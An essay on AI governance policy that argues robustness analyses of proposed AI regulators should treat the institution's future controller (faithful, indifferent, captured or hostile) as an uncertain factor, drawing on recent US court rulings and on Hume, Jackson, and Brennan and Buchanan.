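# Counting the future controller of governance institutions in AI policy robustness analysis

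## Choosing AI governance goals under uncertainty

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and norms through which societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Many proposals would create a new public institution, such as a licensing body whose permission developers need before they train or release a model, or an institute that tests models for dangerous abilities. Suppose one government sets up a public body with the legal power to stop the release of a dangerous model, and the next government runs it. How should people weigh that change of control when they decide whether to create the body?

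An institution's controller is whoever directs its powers, staff and data in practice at a given time, whatever the law says. The founders of an AI regulator can pick its first controller and write rules about how later ones take office, but they cannot pick the later ones. A future administration might run the regulator as its founders hoped, neglect it, or use its powers against companies and critics it dislikes. Anyone who judges a proposed regulator only by what it would do under a friendly controller is making an assumption about the future, just like someone who assumes that AI progress will be slow. AI policy analysts have begun to borrow existing methods for testing such assumptions.

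### Governance goals and the disagreement about them

In a survey of AI governance specialists in October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, used "intermediate goal" to mean a goal that is "more specific and directly actionable than a high-level goal", such as reducing the risk of an existential accident, but less so than a particular intervention. The survey's example from global health was developing cheaper malaria vaccines. In AI policy, creating a licensing body is an intermediate goal, while drafting one clause of the bill is an intervention. "Governance goal" here means the same thing as "intermediate goal".

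The survey went to 229 people, and 107 replied. Among other things, it asked how they would feel about money going to each of 53 candidate goals. A member of the team later wrote that readers might notice odd omissions, because ChatGPT and other events had opened new political opportunities since the survey.

The survey responded to a complaint that Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made in 2021. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser saw very little agreement on which intermediate goals were even net positive. The specialists also disagreed on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe. Muehlhauser was describing a small circle of people concerned above all with humanity's long-run future, and their views may have shifted since. Still, they disagreed about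 whether a goal would do more good than harm, which is worse than disagreeing about the size of its effect. Muehlhauser attributed the disagreement to the many factors that determine a goal's value, only a few of which anyone had studied in depth.

### Deep uncertainty

Textbook decision theory represents a choice about an unknown future as a table. The rows are the available acts, the columns are the ways the world might turn out (the "states"), and each cell holds the consequence of one act in one state. If state *j* has probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, and act *i* has value *u<sub>ij</sub>* in that state, the best act is the one with the largest expected utility, Σ<sub>j</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>u<sub>ij</sub>*. A gambler at a roulette wheel can fill in the whole table because the possible outcomes, their probabilities and the payouts are all known.

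Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes uncertainty as deep when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the events that matter, the actions open to them, the outcomes of those actions, or how good those outcomes would be.

Advanced AI fits the description. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, cites a forecasting tournament in which experienced forecasters and subject specialists debated existential risks for months, with incentives to persuade one another. Their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about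 timelines and risk. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft under the researchers' direction. Some questions are less uncertain than others, though. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, but rate specific dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, as weak ones.

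### How a robustness analysis works

A policy is robust if it does acceptably well across many plausible futures, not only the most likely one. Robust Decision Making, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, is a well-established method for finding such policies. It grew partly out of a dispute there over computer simulations of combat. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force sailed to retake them, and sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war during the long voyage. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight rather than prediction. The sceptics questioned how useful that insight could be if the simulations couldn't be trusted to predict. Lempert answers that a model too poor to predict can still improve a decision if analysts run it many times with different assumptions and find out which ones make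 each plan fail.

An early application to climate policy shows the steps. The analysts first listed four options: a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, or neither. They decided to measure success by global economic output and greenhouse gas emissions in the middle of the century. Then they listed thirty uncertain factors, including the future cost of clean energy, how news of a technology spreads among firms, and the economic damage from a warmer climate.

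A scenario is one combination of values for all these factors. The analysts searched for as varied a collection as they could find, and kept 1,611 scenarios that reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in their projected emissions. They scored every option in every scenario by its regret, the gap between what the option achieved and what the best available option would have achieved in the same scenario:

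regret of option *i* in scenario *j* = max<sub>k</sub>(*u<sub>kj</sub>*) − *u<sub>ij</sub>*

The combination of tax and subsidy had low regret over a wide range of futures. Analysts can judge options by their worst result (maximin) or their largest regret (minimax regret), but those using Robust Decision Making usually favour the option that performs acceptably in the most scenarios.

Next, analysts search for failures, in current practice by using an algorithm to find the few conditions that best separate the scenarios where a policy meets its aims from those where it misses them. They then try to repair the policy, often by making it adaptive, so that it specifies an action to take now, warning signs to watch for, and further actions to take if those signs appear. Probabilities can return at this late stage, when the parties consider how likely the damaging conditions would need to be to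 change their minds, without having to estimate how likely each of 1,611 futures is.

Analysts can also apply this reasoning in reverse, starting with a single policy and working out when it would fail. Helgeson's example is the reservoirs that serve metropolitan Boston. Planners start with the standard that the system should have a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year, then work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs fall short of it. This sorts the many possible climates into two groups, "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists need to estimate only the chance of a climate that is too dry. Someone considering an AI regulator could likewise ask under what conditions it would do more harm than good.

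### What AI scenario exercises vary

Several groups have urged AI policy analysts to work in this way. Convergence Analysis argues for complementing forecasting with scenario planning, which tests strategies against a set of contrasting futures. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends Robust Decision Making by name. In frontier AI safety policies, leading developers set out what they will do as their models grow more dangerous. Mengesha objects that these policies concentrate on prevention and include too little about what happens when it fails, and proposes a public registry where companies, agencies and infrastructure operators would file their planned responses to a library of scenarios.

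Existing exercises differ greatly in how many factors they vary. According to Convergence Analysis, the economist Anton Korinek varied only the time until AGI, using three values: about five years, about twenty years, or business as usual. The developer Anthropic varied only the difficulty of making AI systems safe. In a study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield varied the inputs that drive AI progress, the speed of that progress, the capability of the systems, the number of leading developers, whether those developers are companies or states, and whether they are rivals or partners. These factors have 486 possible combinations, so Hua and Belfield tested the law against each factor separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with more than 15 million combinations, which they reduced to four scenarios using expert forecasts and a computer.

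Governments have taken up the practice too. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five futures for testing their policies. It builds them from six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, the displacement of labour, and global cooperation. Its predecessor, the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, used five uncertainties, one of which included the question of who controls AI systems. Neither list includes who controls the public bodies that oversee those systems.

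Domestic politics appears in the 2026 scenarios only as background. In the scenario with the slowest progress, populist parties campaign against AI and some organisations hold back from using it, but none of the set's uncertainties covers what such a party would do with an AI regulator if it won. The office had a sound reason for leaving out British policy, because officials could hardly use the scenarios to test a policy that the scenarios already contained. It encourages departments to add detail for their own fields, so a team designing a regulator could add a change in who controls it, though the shared baseline will not prompt the team to do so.

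Kilian and colleagues come closest to listing the later controller of a governance institution as a factor. Their factors include the entity that leads the development of advanced AI and the set of international governance bodies in place when it arrives. A change in either would alter the setting in which a regulator works. But both could stay fixed while a regulator passed from a faithful controller to a hostile one, meaning one who uses the regulator against its stated purpose or against the rights of the people it governs. None of these exercises, then, lists the later controller as a factor of its own. This finding covers only a handful of prominent exercises, and some less visible workshop may have done so.

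The omission affects which policies analysts call robust. Sarma and colleagues separate policies that make sense only on certain timelines from those worth having on any. The robust group includes the government's technical expertise, its ability to evaluate AI systems, its means of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination, because these would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through a quite different technology. This is a persuasive argument that these capacities are robust to the course of the technology, but it doesn't show that they are worth having under a controller who wants to misuse them. That may be easy to show for expertise and trend-tracking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes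 and to keep its decision-makers' long-term options as wide as possible. Whether wide options are a benefit depends on how well later decision-makers use them.

Mengesha does consider bad control in the form of capture, where a political faction or the interests an agency oversees come to control it in practice. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the registry's scenarios, partly to prevent capture. This treats capture as a problem to avoid through design, but a robustness analysis would also include futures in which the panel fails to prevent it.

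### Adding the controller to the table

The invented scores in the example below show how much omitting one factor can change an assessment. Each score is the benefit of an institution compared with having no new institution under the same conditions, so a negative score means the country would have been better off without it.

| | Slow progress, faithful controller | Fast progress, faithful controller | Slow progress, hostile controller | Fast progress, hostile controller |
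|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body that can halt a release | 3 | 8 | −3 | −8 |
| Institute that tests and publishes | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst who varied only the speed of progress and assumed a faithful controller would see just the first two columns. The halting body does better in both, so it would be the better choice whatever the probabilities. But it does harm in the other two columns, where the controller is not faithful. The full table therefore doesn't settle which institution to build, although the halting body is still better under a faithful controller, by a wide margin if progress is fast. The first conclusion depended on the unstated assumption that the controller would be faithful.

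In Helgeson's account of how to structure a decision, coarse states save analysts from estimating many probabilities but lump together outcomes that may differ widely. That is what went wrong here, because "fast progress" was treated as one state with one score when it included outcomes scored 8 and −8.

Adding the controller as a factor complicates the analysis in two ways. First, it interacts with the other factors. In the table, a hostile controller does far more harm when progress is fast, and Hua and Belfield's method of testing one factor at a time would miss that. Second, it can undermine adaptive policies, the usual remedy for fragile ones. An adaptive policy relies on the controller of the day to notice the warning signs and take the planned action, but that controller may prefer to ignore the signs or to invoke the emergency powers without them.

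The hardest difficulty is logical. Decision theory generally requires the states of the world (the columns of a decision table) to be independent of the acts (the rows). "The agency is captured" is not independent, because people are more likely to want to capture an agency that can halt a rival's product than one that publishes test results. A better column heading would be "a government inclined to misuse such powers takes office", with capture of the agency entered in the cells as one possible consequence. Even this state is not fully independent of the act if control of a powerful agency helps a government win the next election.

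## Who might control an institution later, and what control means

Analysts need a way to identify an institution's controller before they can add the controller to a table of possible futures. The law that creates an agency usually names a responsible official, but someone else may direct the agency in practice. One way to tell who directs it is to ask whose order the staff would follow if two people gave them conflicting orders.

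### Formal authority and practical direction

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government, is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. But Ted Budd, a Republican senator, addressed his letter about CAISI's reports, *CAISI Letter* (2026), to the National Cyber Director and the White House's director of science and technology policy. Neither runs the Commerce Department, so Budd apparently thought officials outside the department controlled the decision.

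Officials can steer an agency without changing its legal powers. They can choose its leaders. In April 2026, for example, the administration dropped its plan for who would direct CAISI, as described in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Officials can also dismiss an agency's leaders, cut its budget, review its draft rules, or make its ordinary staff easier to fire.

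Formal authority can be greater or smaller than practical control. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, points out that presidents have long been able to fire the head of the Food and Drug Administration at will, yet by custom have left decisions about particular drugs to its scientists. Everyone assumed that presidents could not dismiss members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) over policy, but presidents chose the chair, who set the priorities, so the commission's policy changed with the administration. It imposed net neutrality rules on internet providers under President Obama and repealed them under President Trump's first chair.

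### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the independent agency

For about ninety years, American lawmakers used a standard design to keep regulators at some distance from the president. They put several commissioners in charge, gave them long fixed terms, often reserved seats for both parties, and let the president dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty.

The design rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. William Humphrey was a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. President Franklin Roosevelt fired him without alleging any of the faults listed in the statute. Humphrey died during the dispute, and his estate won his back pay. The Court had held nine years earlier that presidents may dismiss executive officials at will, but it treated the FTC's members as different because their work was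 "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning that they assisted Congress and the courts rather than exercising the president's power.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, and that the president must be able to dismiss the leaders of such an agency at will. It overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which now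 look precarious. But on the same day the Court upheld the protections for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's distinct history.

A licensing body for frontier models would probably do everything that the majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* counted as executive. Ben Rossen, a former FTC staff member now at OpenAI, made this point in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Rossen wrote that if Congress created a commission that could license training runs, order emergency pauses and impose penalties, it could not protect the commission's leaders from dismissal. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that the decision rules out an independent federal agency, one of the most popular proposals in AI governance.

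A body that only tests models and reports to Congress might fare better. The majority left room for agencies that assist Congress and contrasted powers to investigate and inform with powers to enforce. But it declined to define the limits of executive power, so lawmakers could not count on that outcome.

MacCarthy expects the ruling to bring a fairly small increase in presidential control, because presidents could already set an agency's direction by choosing its chair. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC* (2026), stresses that a president can now credibly threaten to dismiss a commissioner over an unwelcome decision in a particular case. MacCarthy's argument is persuasive for general policy, but individual decisions matter more for a licensing body, because a single refusal could keep a company's main product off the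 market. A commissioner who fears dismissal may also give way before the president fires anyone, so a count of dismissals would understate the president's control.

The ruling also makes it more likely that several agencies will turn hostile at once. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, warned in a separate opinion that presidents can now combine powers that different commissions used to hold. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by the FCC, then face a new FTC rule against one of its usual practices and a workplace-safety case. Analysts should therefore usually assume that the controllers of separate federal regulators change together, so a second federal agency would be a weak check on the first.

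Gorsuch also said that Congress very possibly would not have delegated so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control it. Taking the power back is harder than granting it. Congress can create an agency by a simple majority, but a president who likes having its powers can veto a bill to remove them, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Lawmakers also have to consider that a court might strike down a safeguard but leave the agency's powers intact. In earlier cases of this kind, the Court cancelled the protection from dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force.

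The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, before an agency acts. The Senate could then stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members. These rules would make misuse harder, but they would also slow the agency down or leave it unable to act.

### Kinds of controller and how they fail

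An institution can disappoint its founders in several ways, with different consequences. Misuse means turning its powers, staff or data against its stated purpose or against people's rights. Selective enforcement means applying a legitimate rule to some people or companies but not to others in the same position. Neglect means leaving the institution's powers unused, and abolition means closing it or repealing its powers.

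If a later controller abolishes the institution, the founders lose their effort and the benefits they hoped for. If the controller neglects it, they lose much the same, and the public may also believe that someone is checking when nobody is. Misuse is worse because it can leave a country worse off than if the founders had built nothing. Selective enforcement can do the same.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is a case of abolition. It required developers of models that posed serious risks to tell the government when they were training them, and to share the results of tests in which people tried to make the models do harm. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Revoking the order did not turn its reporting rules against anyone, so an analyst who counted the revocation as misuse would exaggerate the danger of creating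 such rules. The revocation does show how briefly reporting rules can last when they rest on an executive order alone.

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction. In June 2025 the department renamed it CAISI and changed its mission from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* Some of the original work continued, since the administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The reported order to stop publishing was at worst neglect if officials wanted a short pause while they set up a new process, but it was misuse if they wanted to hide unwelcome results.

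The table below lists six kinds of controller and how each is most likely to fail. Real controllers can fit more than one row.

| Controller | What the controller wants from the institution | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | To serve its stated purpose | Honest mistakes, such as blocking a harmless model |
| Indifferent | Very little | Neglect, such as vacant posts and late tests |
| Captured by industry | To protect established companies | Selective enforcement that favours them over newcomers |
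| Hostile but removable | Leverage over critics and rivals | Selective enforcement or other misuse |
| Authoritarian successor | To stay in power indefinitely | Misuse against the opposition |
| Foreign occupier | Records, technology and skilled staff | Misuse of whatever the institution has collected |

An authoritarian successor is a ruler whom voters cannot remove in a fair election and whom courts and legislatures cannot effectively check. Such a ruler might misuse a licensing body in the same ways as a hostile but removable president, such as by denying licences to companies that serve the opposition. Unlike the president's misuse, which can end at the next election, the authoritarian's has no such end date and may entrench the ruler further by weakening people who might have organised a challenge.

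A foreign occupier can ignore the country's laws, so legal limits on a regulator's powers would offer no protection. The harm would depend on what the occupier found in the regulator's records, perhaps a list of the country's largest data centres or unpublished results that show how to make a model help with an attack. The only reliable protection is not to keep such records, or to be able to destroy them in time. But a regulator that keeps few records may be worse at its job under a faithful controller.

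Attempts to keep an institution away from one kind of controller can make another more likely. Wilf-Townsend would give much of the routine testing of AI developers to independent private auditors, partly because a president could not dismiss their leaders by letter. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that companies might then come to control the auditors, and cites a study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Auditors routinely under-reported pollution when the firms they audited chose and paid them. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

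### A grid of scenarios and controllers

The grid below scores a licensing body that must approve each frontier model before its release. It covers three AI scenarios, each under three controllers. As before, the scores are invented, and each compares having the body with not having it in the same conditions.

| | Faithful | Indifferent | Hostile but removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, many developers | 1: catches a few flaws, causes some delay | −1: adds paperwork, catches nothing | −2: holds up critics' products |
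| Fast progress, several close rivals | 6: stops a dangerous release | −1: approves everything, reassures the public | −5: gives allies a decisive lead |
| Fast progress, one developer far ahead | 8: imposes safeguards on the leader | −3: approves everything, so nobody else checks | −9: trades approval for control of the leader's model |

The scores in the first column are all positive and differ by at most 7 points. The scores in the bottom row, where only the controller changes, differ by 17. An analyst who filled in only the first column would call the licensing body robust, having studied only the less important of the two uncertainties.

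Filling in only the first column would also hide a conflict between remedies. Suppose the law lets a developer release a model if the licensing body has not objected within sixty days. A hostile controller could not block a company by delaying its application, but an indifferent controller would let every model through unchecked. If the law instead forbids release until the body approves, an indifferent controller would stop all releases, and a hostile one could punish a company by doing nothing. Requiring a minimum number of commissioners, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible safeguard, has the same drawback, because when too few are in office it prevents both abuse and proper use of the body's powers.

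An indifferent controller calls for different safeguards than a hostile one. Guaranteed funding and inspection deadlines would help against indifference, but more money and staff could make a hostile controller more dangerous. An analyst who treats all bad controllers alike would miss this trade-off.

### Who counts as hostile

It is hardest to judge whether a controller is working against an institution's stated purpose or people's rights when that controller has just won an election. Suppose a party promises to turn a safety institute into an agency that promotes domestic AI companies, wins, and keeps its promise. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* notes that Trump's repeal of Biden's order also fulfilled a campaign promise. MacCarthy regards swings in regulatory philosophy after elections as part of democracy, and asks whether anyone wants presidents to be unable to deliver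 the protections they campaigned on.

Whether a new government is hostile depends partly on how it changes an institution's purpose. Biden had the AI Safety Institute created by executive direction, so his successor could openly give it a new mission by the same means, and someone who then followed that mission would be running it faithfully. If Congress had written the original purpose into a statute, a president who ignored the statute would be hostile even after a landslide. Winning an election also doesn't excuse using an agency against people's rights. But the founders lose the benefits they expected whether or not the change is lawful, so a robustness analysis should score a lawful change of purpose as a separate possible future.

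An agency can also be both captured and competent. A licensing body's examiners might all come from the largest developers and hope to return to them. They might be better than anyone else at finding dangerous flaws, and still write requirements that only their former employers can afford to meet. Large developers want to prevent the theft of their models about as much as the public does, so this body might set good security standards but judge poorly whether a leading company's new model is too risky to sell. It should therefore get a separate score for each task. Its competence would make things worse if its controller wanted to do harm.

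The most common difficulty is that one side may see a controller as hostile while the other sees it as the legitimate government. In early 2024, twenty state attorneys general, all Republicans according to State AG Report's *Republican AGs Express Concern over Potential for Political Bias*, objected to Biden's executive order on AI. Shaw (2024), in *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech*, reported that they called its reporting rules a "pretext" for finding out who was developing AI models and pressing those developers to suit the administration. They expected officials to censor answers in the name of fighting disinformation. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) warned of informal pressure from a "captured executive branch", and gave as evidence a Google paper on its Gemini model that cited the order. The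 citation shows that Google paid attention to the order, but not that officials pressed the company to change its model.

After the 2024 election, the policy writer Dean Ball reported in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that many Republicans had come to see AI safety as a progressive cause or a new form of censorship by technology companies. Ball thought they were "not wholly wrong", because federal guidance on AI risk also asked companies to consider issues such as equity and the environment. On this view, officials had already used AI safety for other purposes before Trump took office. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) likewise judged that the new administration was targeting the order's diversity provisions, not its engineering standards.

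Critics of the Trump administration have made similar accusations. Brookings objected in 2025 that new executive orders imposed a largely undefined ideological filter on AI developers. In February 2026, the Defense Department designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused certain contract terms. EFF, a digital-rights group, called the sanctions unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. By then a federal court had temporarily blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them from everyone. The Center for American Progress, a left-of-centre think tank, said the administration's steps together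 amounted to licensing without a statute.

The evidence for the charge of selective enforcement is mixed. Lawfare, a law and security publication, noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyberattack abilities. But the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model on security grounds, according to a report quoted by Mowshowitz, and Wilf-Townsend accepts that officials had real reasons to worry about powerful hacking tools.

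The two sides fear different people but object to much the same conduct. The attorneys general complained in 2024 of an "opaque and undemocratic process" and a "governmental black box". Wilf-Townsend complains that the actions of 2026 were unilateral and opaque, followed no published standards and appeared to single out one company. The Trump administration itself accepts part of the principle behind these complaints. Its legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers for partisan ends, as Techdirt's *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy* points out.

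Analysts can describe a hostile controller by conduct that outsiders can check, such as unexplained orders, unpublished standards, and different treatment of companies with similar models. Hostile control is also easier to recognize when the institution has a narrow stated purpose. Outsiders can tell fairly easily whether officials have stopped testing models for their ability to help make biological weapons, but almost any official can claim to be promoting responsible AI. Where people still disagree about who is hostile, each side can name the administration it fears most, and the analyst can run the analysis with each as the hostile controller to check whether the institution does acceptably well both times.

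## The case for designing institutions as if bad rulers will hold them

Once analysts have described the controller they fear, they have to decide how heavily to weigh that controller. Thinkers in a long political tradition would weigh it very heavily. Some would design every institution as if a bad ruler were certain to hold it, but their arguments usually support a weaker conclusion.

### Hume's maxim and Jackson's loaded weapon

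The most quoted line in this tradition comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). Hume reported that political writers had made it a maxim that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", meaning someone who pursues only private interest. Otherwise people's liberty and property would depend on their rulers' goodwill, which Hume considered no security at all.

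Hume accepted the maxim but found it strange that something "false in fact" should be true in politics. He thought the explanation lay in how people behave in groups. Concern for their honour restrains individuals, but politicians who do wrong for their party can count on its approval and soon learn to ignore their opponents' complaints. Voting makes this worse, because if self-interest sways only a majority of an assembly, the whole assembly acts as if none of its members cared about the public.

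Most of the essay concerns why the House of Commons had not stripped the Crown of its powers. The Commons controlled the Crown's money, so it could have taken those powers one by one, and the maxim implies that a house full of knaves would have. Hume's answer was that the Crown had many offices and honours to give away, so most members would have lost by weakening it. Critics called this patronage corruption, but Hume thought the constitution needed some of it. He was therefore advising designers to set one group's self-interest against another's, rather than to keep everyone's power small.

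Hume's essay ends with a problem that designers of an AI regulator also face. One person always holds the Crown's power, and kings and ministers differ in ambition, ability and popularity. An amount of power that is "too great in one hand" may therefore be too small in another, and Hume saw no way to set an amount that would suit every holder.

Two centuries later, Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court worried about powers that outlast their first use. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had defied a wartime military order excluding people of Japanese ancestry from parts of the West Coast. Jackson dissented, arguing that a military order would probably end with the emergency, but a ruling that the Constitution allowed such orders would remain. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon", he wrote,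 available to any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

Jackson's argument doesn't depend on later officials being worse than present ones, because a power that passes through many hands is more likely to reach a bad official than a power that expires. Jackson also had little faith in safeguards applied afterwards, and wrote that courts could not restrain unscrupulous people who had gained command of the war power. The comparison with an AI regulator is imperfect, because a precedent stays in force without funding, while an agency needs money and staff every year and may decay before a hostile controller arrives.

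### Brennan and Buchanan's premises

Neither Hume nor Jackson said how much weight designers should give to the possibility of a bad ruler. The economists Brennan and Buchanan (1985) tried to work this out in chapter 4 of *The Reason of Rules*, where they ask what designers should assume about the motives of future officeholders. They recommend assuming *Homo economicus*, the self-interested person of economic theory, though they concede that this is more cynical than the evidence about actual people warrants.

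They begin by accepting that some officials are public-spirited, and that every restriction therefore does some harm. Their example is a constitutional amendment, much discussed in the early 1980s, that would have required the US government to balance its budget. The amendment would restrain politicians who ran up deficits for their own advantage, but it might also stop far-sighted ones from steadying the economy. How strict the rule should be depends on how many politicians of each kind there are and what each kind would do.

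The next premise is that harm rises more than proportionally with abuse. Brennan and Buchanan illustrate this with monopolies. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the profit-maximising price and the other half charge the competitive price. The best single prediction of a monopolist's price is halfway between the two. But the loss to society from a high price is roughly a triangle, with an area equal to half the price increase multiplied by the fall in output. At the halfway price, both the price increase and the fall in output are half as large, so the loss is only a quarter of the full triangle. Since half the firms cause the full loss and half cause none, the expected loss is half the full triangle. An analyst who calculated the loss from the average price would therefore underestimate it by a factor of two.

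Suppose that a ruler who distorts an institution's decisions by *d* does harm *d*². If rulers distort by 0 or 10 with equal chance, the average distortion is 5, and a ruler who distorted by 5 would do a harm of 25. The expected harm, however, is (0 + 100)/2 = 50. Expected harm exceeds the harm done by the average ruler whenever the harm function is convex, meaning that its slope keeps getting steeper. To represent all rulers in this example by a single one, an analyst would have to choose a ruler who distorts by about 7.1, the square root of 50.

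The remaining premise is that people who would misuse power are especially likely to seek it. Brennan and Buchanan compare this to Gresham's law in economics, which holds that bad money drives out good. If a government auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidders would include whoever planned to exploit it most. Positions of power likewise attract people who value power highly, including those who want to impose a moral project that most citizens don't share. People who only want everyone's interests to count may not care enough to fight for the job.

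Brennan and Buchanan also use "Gresham's law" for an argument they take from Thomas Hobbes, that a few wicked people can make everyone else behave badly in self-defence. In their example, two people each gain $4 if both cooperate. Someone who exploits a cooperator gains $5 and costs the other $20, and if both try to exploit, neither gains. A mildly altruistic person, who values a stranger's dollar at ten cents, would cooperate with someone sure to do the same. But with these payoffs, that person should cooperate with a stranger only if the chance that the stranger will cooperate is above about 93% (Brennan and Buchanan put it at 90%), so decent people can be driven to exploit others even when fewer than one person in ten is a knave.

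Some of these premises are weaker than others when the institution is an AI regulator. The claim about who seeks office is plausible, but governments don't auction offices, and voters and legislators can sometimes recognise a bad candidate. An analyst who estimates the frequency of bad rulers from past officeholders, rather than from the general public, has already counted much of this effect.

Convexity is harder to assume. It is reasonable where abuses build on one another. An official who delays one critic's product harms one company, but delaying every critic's product may weaken the whole opposition. However, flagrant abuse may provoke courts and the press more than petty abuse does, so harm could level off. Compared with an indifferent controller, a faithful one can also add more benefit than a hostile one adds harm. In the invented grid of controllers above, a licensing body facing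 one dominant developer scored 8 under a faithful controller, −3 under an indifferent one and −9 under a hostile one. If faithful and hostile controllers are equally likely, the expected score is −0.5, so an analyst who treated the indifferent controller as typical would underrate the body.

### Expected harm and the worst case

People draw two different conclusions from Brennan and Buchanan's argument. One is that designers should count bad rulers at their true expected harm, rather than planning for an average ruler. The other is that designers should assume the worst ruler outright, as if nobody else could hold office. Keeping the same harm function and changing only the chance of the ruler who distorts by 10 separates them:

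| Chance of the bad ruler | Harm done by the average ruler | Expected harm | Harm if the bad ruler is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

If the bad ruler's probability is *p*, planning for the average ruler understates the harm by a factor of 1/*p*, and assuming the worst overstates it by the same factor. At a 10% chance, both are wrong by a factor of ten. Convexity shows that the first column of harms is too low, but it gives no reason to use the last one. Assuming the worst requires another argument, such as a principle that policies should be judged only by their worst result.

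The convexity argument also doesn't justify extra pessimism once an analyst has listed the possible controllers separately. Each controller then has its own probability and score, and the hostile controller's score already includes the large harm. Raising that controller's probability to be safe would count the same harm twice. The adjustment that Brennan and Buchanan recommend is for people who imagine a single representative ruler.

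Brennan and Buchanan first say that the right assumption lies "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole" than the average does. Within a few pages, they recommend "something reasonably close" to the pure profit-maximiser, then defend *Homo economicus* in general and quote Hume's maxim. This stronger recommendation would be roughly right if knaves were common, but the convexity argument alone doesn't show that they are. Buchanan went further in a passage on taxation, quoted in Farrant and Paganelli's *Are Two Knaves Better than One?* (2005), where he proposed modelling all governments as trying to raise as much revenue as they could. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) say that the usual case for strict constitutions also goes directly from disproportionate harm to laws strict enough for the worst case.

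Some defenders of the worst-case assumption compare the harm from being wrong in each direction. As Farrant and Paganelli set out the argument, rules made for knaves are either harmless or somewhat inefficient if the rulers turn out to be angels, while rules made for angels do great damage if the rulers are knaves. The argument works when "somewhat inefficient" is accurate, as it would be for a rule that makes a regulator publish its reasons. The phrase might be badly wrong for a decision to let nobody halt the release of a dangerous model, because that precaution could allow a disaster that an honest regulator would have prevented.

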